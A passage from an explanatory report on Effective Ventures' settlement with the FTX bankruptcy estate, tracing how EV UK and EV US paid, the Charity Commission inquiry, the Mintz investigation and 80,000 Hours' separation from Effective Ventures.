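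The Charity Commission's report, which covers only the British charity, puts EV UK's payment at $4,246,503.16. Subtracting that from the announced total leaves $22,540,000 for EV US, which matches the court filing. When the report came out, Habryka thought its figure was "directly in conflict" with the $26.8 million total, but guessed that it covered only EV UK, which another reader confirmed. The £3,340,021 in EV UK's accounts is the same payment in pounds, at about $1.27 to the pound.

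A note in those accounts lists donations from the FTX Foundation to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) of £1,478,708 in the year to June 2022 and £2,766,546 in the following year. The total, £4,245,254, was worth more than $5 million, well above the settlement. But the same number in dollars would be within $1,300 of the settlement, so the note probably gives dollar amounts with pound signs. Alternatively, some of the money may have arrived in late 2021, before the period that the settlement covered. If the amounts are in dollars, EV UK had received less than $1.5 million from the foundation by June 2022. Most of that was probably the $1 million award to Non-trivial Pursuits, which would leave under $480,000 for all the other British projects, including 80,000 Hours.

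### Who bore the cost

Effective Ventures said that all the funds for the settlement had either come from FTX or been used "with the knowledge and support of their original donor". It wanted to reassure people that their donations to its projects would not pay for the settlement.

For 80,000 Hours, EV UK's accounts for the year to June 2023 bear this out. EV UK put its FTX money into a separate "ringfenced" fund and charged the whole settlement to it:

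| | 80,000 Hours fund | Ring-fenced FTX fund |
|---|---|---|
| Balance at 1 July 2022 | £1,918,507 | None |
| Income | £7,379,956 | £3,580,291 |
| Ordinary spending | £5,184,765 | None |
| Settlement with the FTX estate | None | £3,340,021 |
| Transfer in | £2,025,000 | None |
| Balance at 30 June 2023 | £6,138,698 | £240,270 |

The £2,025,000 transfer was a swap. With the donor's permission, the Centre for Effective Altruism gave 80,000 Hours money held in Britain and took the same amount from 80,000 Hours' funds at EV US. This let 80,000 Hours cover its British costs for longer but did not increase its total funds.

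The ring-fenced fund took in more than the FTX Foundation gave EV UK that year, so part of it must have covered donations from before July 2022. The accounts don't show where that part came from. The £240,270 left over may be an exchange gain, since EV UK held mostly pounds and the pound rose against the dollar before the end of June.

EV UK spent £1,541,183 of its unrestricted funds on costs arising from FTX's collapse, but used none of those funds for the settlement itself. The costs came from the Atlas Fellowship and Project Solve, two projects for young people that had received FTX money through EV US but spent some of it through EV UK. When FTX failed, EV US ring-fenced the money it still had, so EV UK had to cover their costs at EV UK itself.

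Robinson's *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*, a retrospective by the chief executive of EV US, calls a related mistake embarrassing. In 2022, some projects spent money that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid. In effect, they spent unrestricted money that Effective Ventures had not allocated to any project.

EV UK's free reserves fell from £11.8 million to £1.6 million during the year. Most of the fall came from an accounting change, in which EV UK stopped counting money that now belonged to the Centre for Effective Altruism and EA Funds, a grantmaking project. Even so, EV UK had much less general money to meet a new claim than its earlier accounts suggested.

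Less is public about how EV US paid. ProPublica's summary shows that its net assets fell from $56.1 million to $43.2 million in the year to June 2023, even though it reported a surplus of $9.1 million. Items outside ordinary income and spending therefore reduced its net assets by about $22 million. The settlement is the obvious explanation, but the summary doesn't itemise the reduction.

Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy was covering the cost. Effective Ventures replied in the thread that it had already secured the funding and that, apart from FTX's own money, it would not use money donors had previously given to a specific project. It didn't name the donor or donors who had agreed to help, or say how much of the $22.54 million they had covered.

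### Was any of the money for 80,000 Hours?

According to a reader's summary of the court filing, most of the money from the 2022 payments to EV US was for the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview. Another $2.5 million was for the Atlas Fellowship, and about $750,000 each went to Giving What We Can and the Long-Term Future Fund, part of EA Funds. 80,000 Hours is not in the summary.

This is better evidence than the Future Fund's public list because it concerns money that FTX actually paid. It also covers the charity through which 80,000 Hours was more likely to have received a large grant. EV UK's separate figures for the previous year show that its own 80,000 Hours fund took in only £473,908, so more than 90% of the £5.7 million in the combined accounts must have reached 80,000 Hours through EV US or been money that EV US already held.

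Someone listing the main recipients would probably have noticed a grant of several million dollars but might have overlooked a smaller one. Project Solve isn't in the summary either, although EV UK's accounts confirm that the FTX Foundation funded it through EV US. There is no similar breakdown for the $4.2 million that EV UK received.

### What the charities got in return

EV UK's November 2023 settlement included a general release "from all possible claims from the FTX estate". Without one, the estate could have accepted the 2022 money and later demanded more, such as the return of an older donation. The release also protected 80,000 Hours, but it bound only the estate and did not stop regulators or anyone else from making claims.

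The EV US agreement also freed the charity from handing over documents and testimony, according to the reader who went through the filing. The estate kept its right to demand evidence from EV UK, which presumably had much of the same information.

People who had received FTX money as grants from EV US also gained some reassurance. According to the filing, pursuing many small recipients would cost too much, and some might have defences of their own. The reader cautioned that lawyers routinely mention such difficulties when asking a judge to approve a settlement.

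### The Charity Commission's inquiry

EV UK reported itself to the Charity Commission on 19 November 2022, eight days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. It told the regulator that it held £3.3 million and a further $300,000 from FTX or related entities. The Commission opened a formal inquiry on 19 December and published its report on 22 May 2024.

The Commission approved of how the trustees had handled the money. The trustees had set it aside and obtained clearance from the National Crime Agency. A British organisation can seek this clearance when it suspects that money it wants to move came from crime. The trustees had also excluded Beckstead and MacAskill from discussions and decisions about the bankruptcy.

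The Commission played no part in the settlement. The trustees took independent legal advice, decided to settle and told the Commission afterwards. Its report is therefore not a ruling on whether EV UK owed the full amount or could have negotiated a lower one.

The Commission was more critical of how EV UK had operated before the collapse. Two trustees also had roles at the FTX Foundation or its Future Fund, so it was not always clear which organisation they were acting for. New trustees did not have to declare possible conflicts of interest until October 2022, a month before FTX failed. The charity had financial policies but did not follow them or review them regularly as its income grew, and it had no dedicated finance team until 2022.

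Effective Ventures (2024) gave an accurate but flattering response, welcoming the finding of no wrongdoing and emphasising the trustees' quick reaction. One reader of its forum post about the report was frustrated that a core organisation in a movement critical of ineffective charities had lacked basic controls. Another summed up the findings as substandard practice that the charity had since put right.

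### The Mintz investigation

Soon after FTX collapsed, Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX and Alameda. The investigators conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. They finished in September 2023 and found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures, including trustees, employees and the leaders of projects such as 80,000 Hours, had known about Bankman-Fried's fraud.

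Halperin (2023), the former federal prosecutor who led the investigation, confirmed this account and pointed to the trial testimony of three of Bankman-Fried's colleagues. All three had pleaded guilty, and they testified that only they and Bankman-Fried had known about the fraud.

Effective Ventures didn't publish the full findings. It said publishing them could reveal what people had told the investigators in confidence and waive legal privilege, which protects communications with lawyers from disclosure. Outsiders therefore can't check what Mintz asked or whether it found poor judgement short of complicity. One purpose of the investigation was also to prepare Effective Ventures for possible legal action, which gave it a reason to want a thorough investigation but not to publish the results.

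Rebecca Kagan, who left the EV US board in 2023 over disagreements about FTX, wanted an external investigation with public results. She believed there had been "extensive and significant mistakes", as quoted in *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF*. Robinson disagreed, arguing that anything new would probably have to come from people with legal or reputational reasons to keep quiet. He thought an investigator might have to promise them anonymity, which would make the published findings too vague to restore much trust. Legal fees for the Mintz investigation and related work had already passed $750,000, and he thought the money for another investigation could do more good elsewhere.

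Kagan and Robinson were partly addressing different questions. Mintz's finding is good evidence that the leaders of 80,000 Hours didn't know about the fraud, but it doesn't settle whether they should have been more wary of Bankman-Fried.

### How other recipients settled

GiveWell, which recommends charities working mainly on global health, got a larger discount. It had received $1.5 million of FTX money through the nonprofit New Venture Fund and passed it on to its top charities in May 2022. The estate proposed that GiveWell and the New Venture Fund each repay half, less legal and administrative costs. GiveWell returned $625,000 in May 2024, and the agreement protected the recipient charities from claims.

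GiveWell paid from its unrestricted funds, so people who had given to it for general purposes bore the cost. Effective Ventures repaid all of its 2022 money and got no discount for costs, although EV US kept the older donations, about a tenth of its total. The difference may be due to the size of the sums and to GiveWell being one step removed from FTX. Effective Ventures would also have had a weaker case in court, because two of its trustees had helped run the foundation that gave the money.

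The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports research on threats to humanity's survival, returned all its FTX funds, as Effective Ventures did.

### Fourteen months without a permanent chief executive

Howie Lempel left his post at 80,000 Hours in November 2022 because of the crisis and became interim chief executive of EV UK, which until then had relied on its volunteer board to make decisions. Brenton Mayer ran 80,000 Hours in the meantime. Lempel led EV UK until the end of 2023 but did not return to his old post. Niel Bowerman became the permanent chief executive of 80,000 Hours in January 2024, after what 80,000 Hours (2025) calls "a prolonged period of interim arrangements".

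In November and December 2022, Effective Ventures, on legal advice, also required 80,000 Hours and its other projects to get central approval for all public communications about FTX. From February 2023, staff needed approval only to discuss Effective Ventures' legal structure or its relationship with FTX. Robinson explains that a careless remark from one project could have created legal risks for all of them, including those with no interest in discussing FTX.

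These rules help explain why 80,000 Hours wrote at length about its praise for Bankman-Fried and almost nothing about money. Staff would probably have needed approval to say whether it had received an FTX grant in 2022, because that concerned Effective Ventures' relationship with FTX. Robinson recalls that it took time even to work out how much FTX money Effective Ventures held.

Growth continued despite the disruption. Between 2022 and 2024, 80,000 Hours increased its staff by 53%, and the time people spent on its content rose by 30%. The grants listed by Open Philanthropy were a large part of what made this possible:

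| Year in grant title | Grants to 80,000 Hours |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $4,250,000 |
| 2023 | $15,917,238 |
| 2024 | $6,600,000 |
| 2025 | $2,700,000 |

Open Philanthropy's grants to 80,000 Hours totaled almost four times as much in 2023 as in 2022, but the increase doesn't show that Open Philanthropy was replacing FTX money. All five grants in 2023 were for general support or marketing, and 80,000 Hours was already planning to expand. A grant can also pay for more than one year's work.

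Open Philanthropy was a much larger donor to Effective Ventures as a whole than FTX was, even before FTX collapsed. It gave EV UK £38.3 million in the year to June 2022, while the FTX Foundation gave at most £1.5 million. The following year, Open Philanthropy gave £39 million, nearly two-thirds of the charity's donations and grants. 80,000 Hours and the other British projects therefore depended heavily on one funder's decisions, but that dependence predated FTX's failure.

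### Leaving Effective Ventures

Effective Ventures announced the settlement and its own break-up in the same post. Now that it considered matters with the estate resolved, it planned to turn 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism and its other projects into independent organisations within about two years. EV UK's trustees had decided on this in November 2023, the month they settled.

FTX was only part of the reason the projects were leaving Effective Ventures. Most of them wanted to leave, according to Robinson, and they differed in how much risk they would take and how openly they wanted to associate with effective altruism. But FTX's bankruptcy had also shown the main danger of sharing a legal entity.

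80,000 Hours completed its separation on 31 March 2025, according to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s accounts for the year to June 2025, or on 1 April, according to 80,000 Hours. Presumably 31 March was its last day inside the charity and 1 April its first day outside.

Two British organisations took over, each with its own board. 80,000 Hours (2025) announced that 80,000 Hours Limited, a nonprofit, would run the website, podcast, job board and advice service, while 80,000 Hours Foundation, a registered charity, would handle donations. A staff member later explained that 80,000 Hours needed both because donations to a charity get better tax treatment, but some of its work, such as advising someone considering a job at a for-profit company, may not count as charitable under British rules. The foundation therefore pays only for work that is clearly charitable.

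The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Building sustainable momentum* (2026) reported that CEA was still part of Effective Ventures because its separation had taken longer than planned. EV UK expects to close in 2026 or later, once its remaining projects have left.
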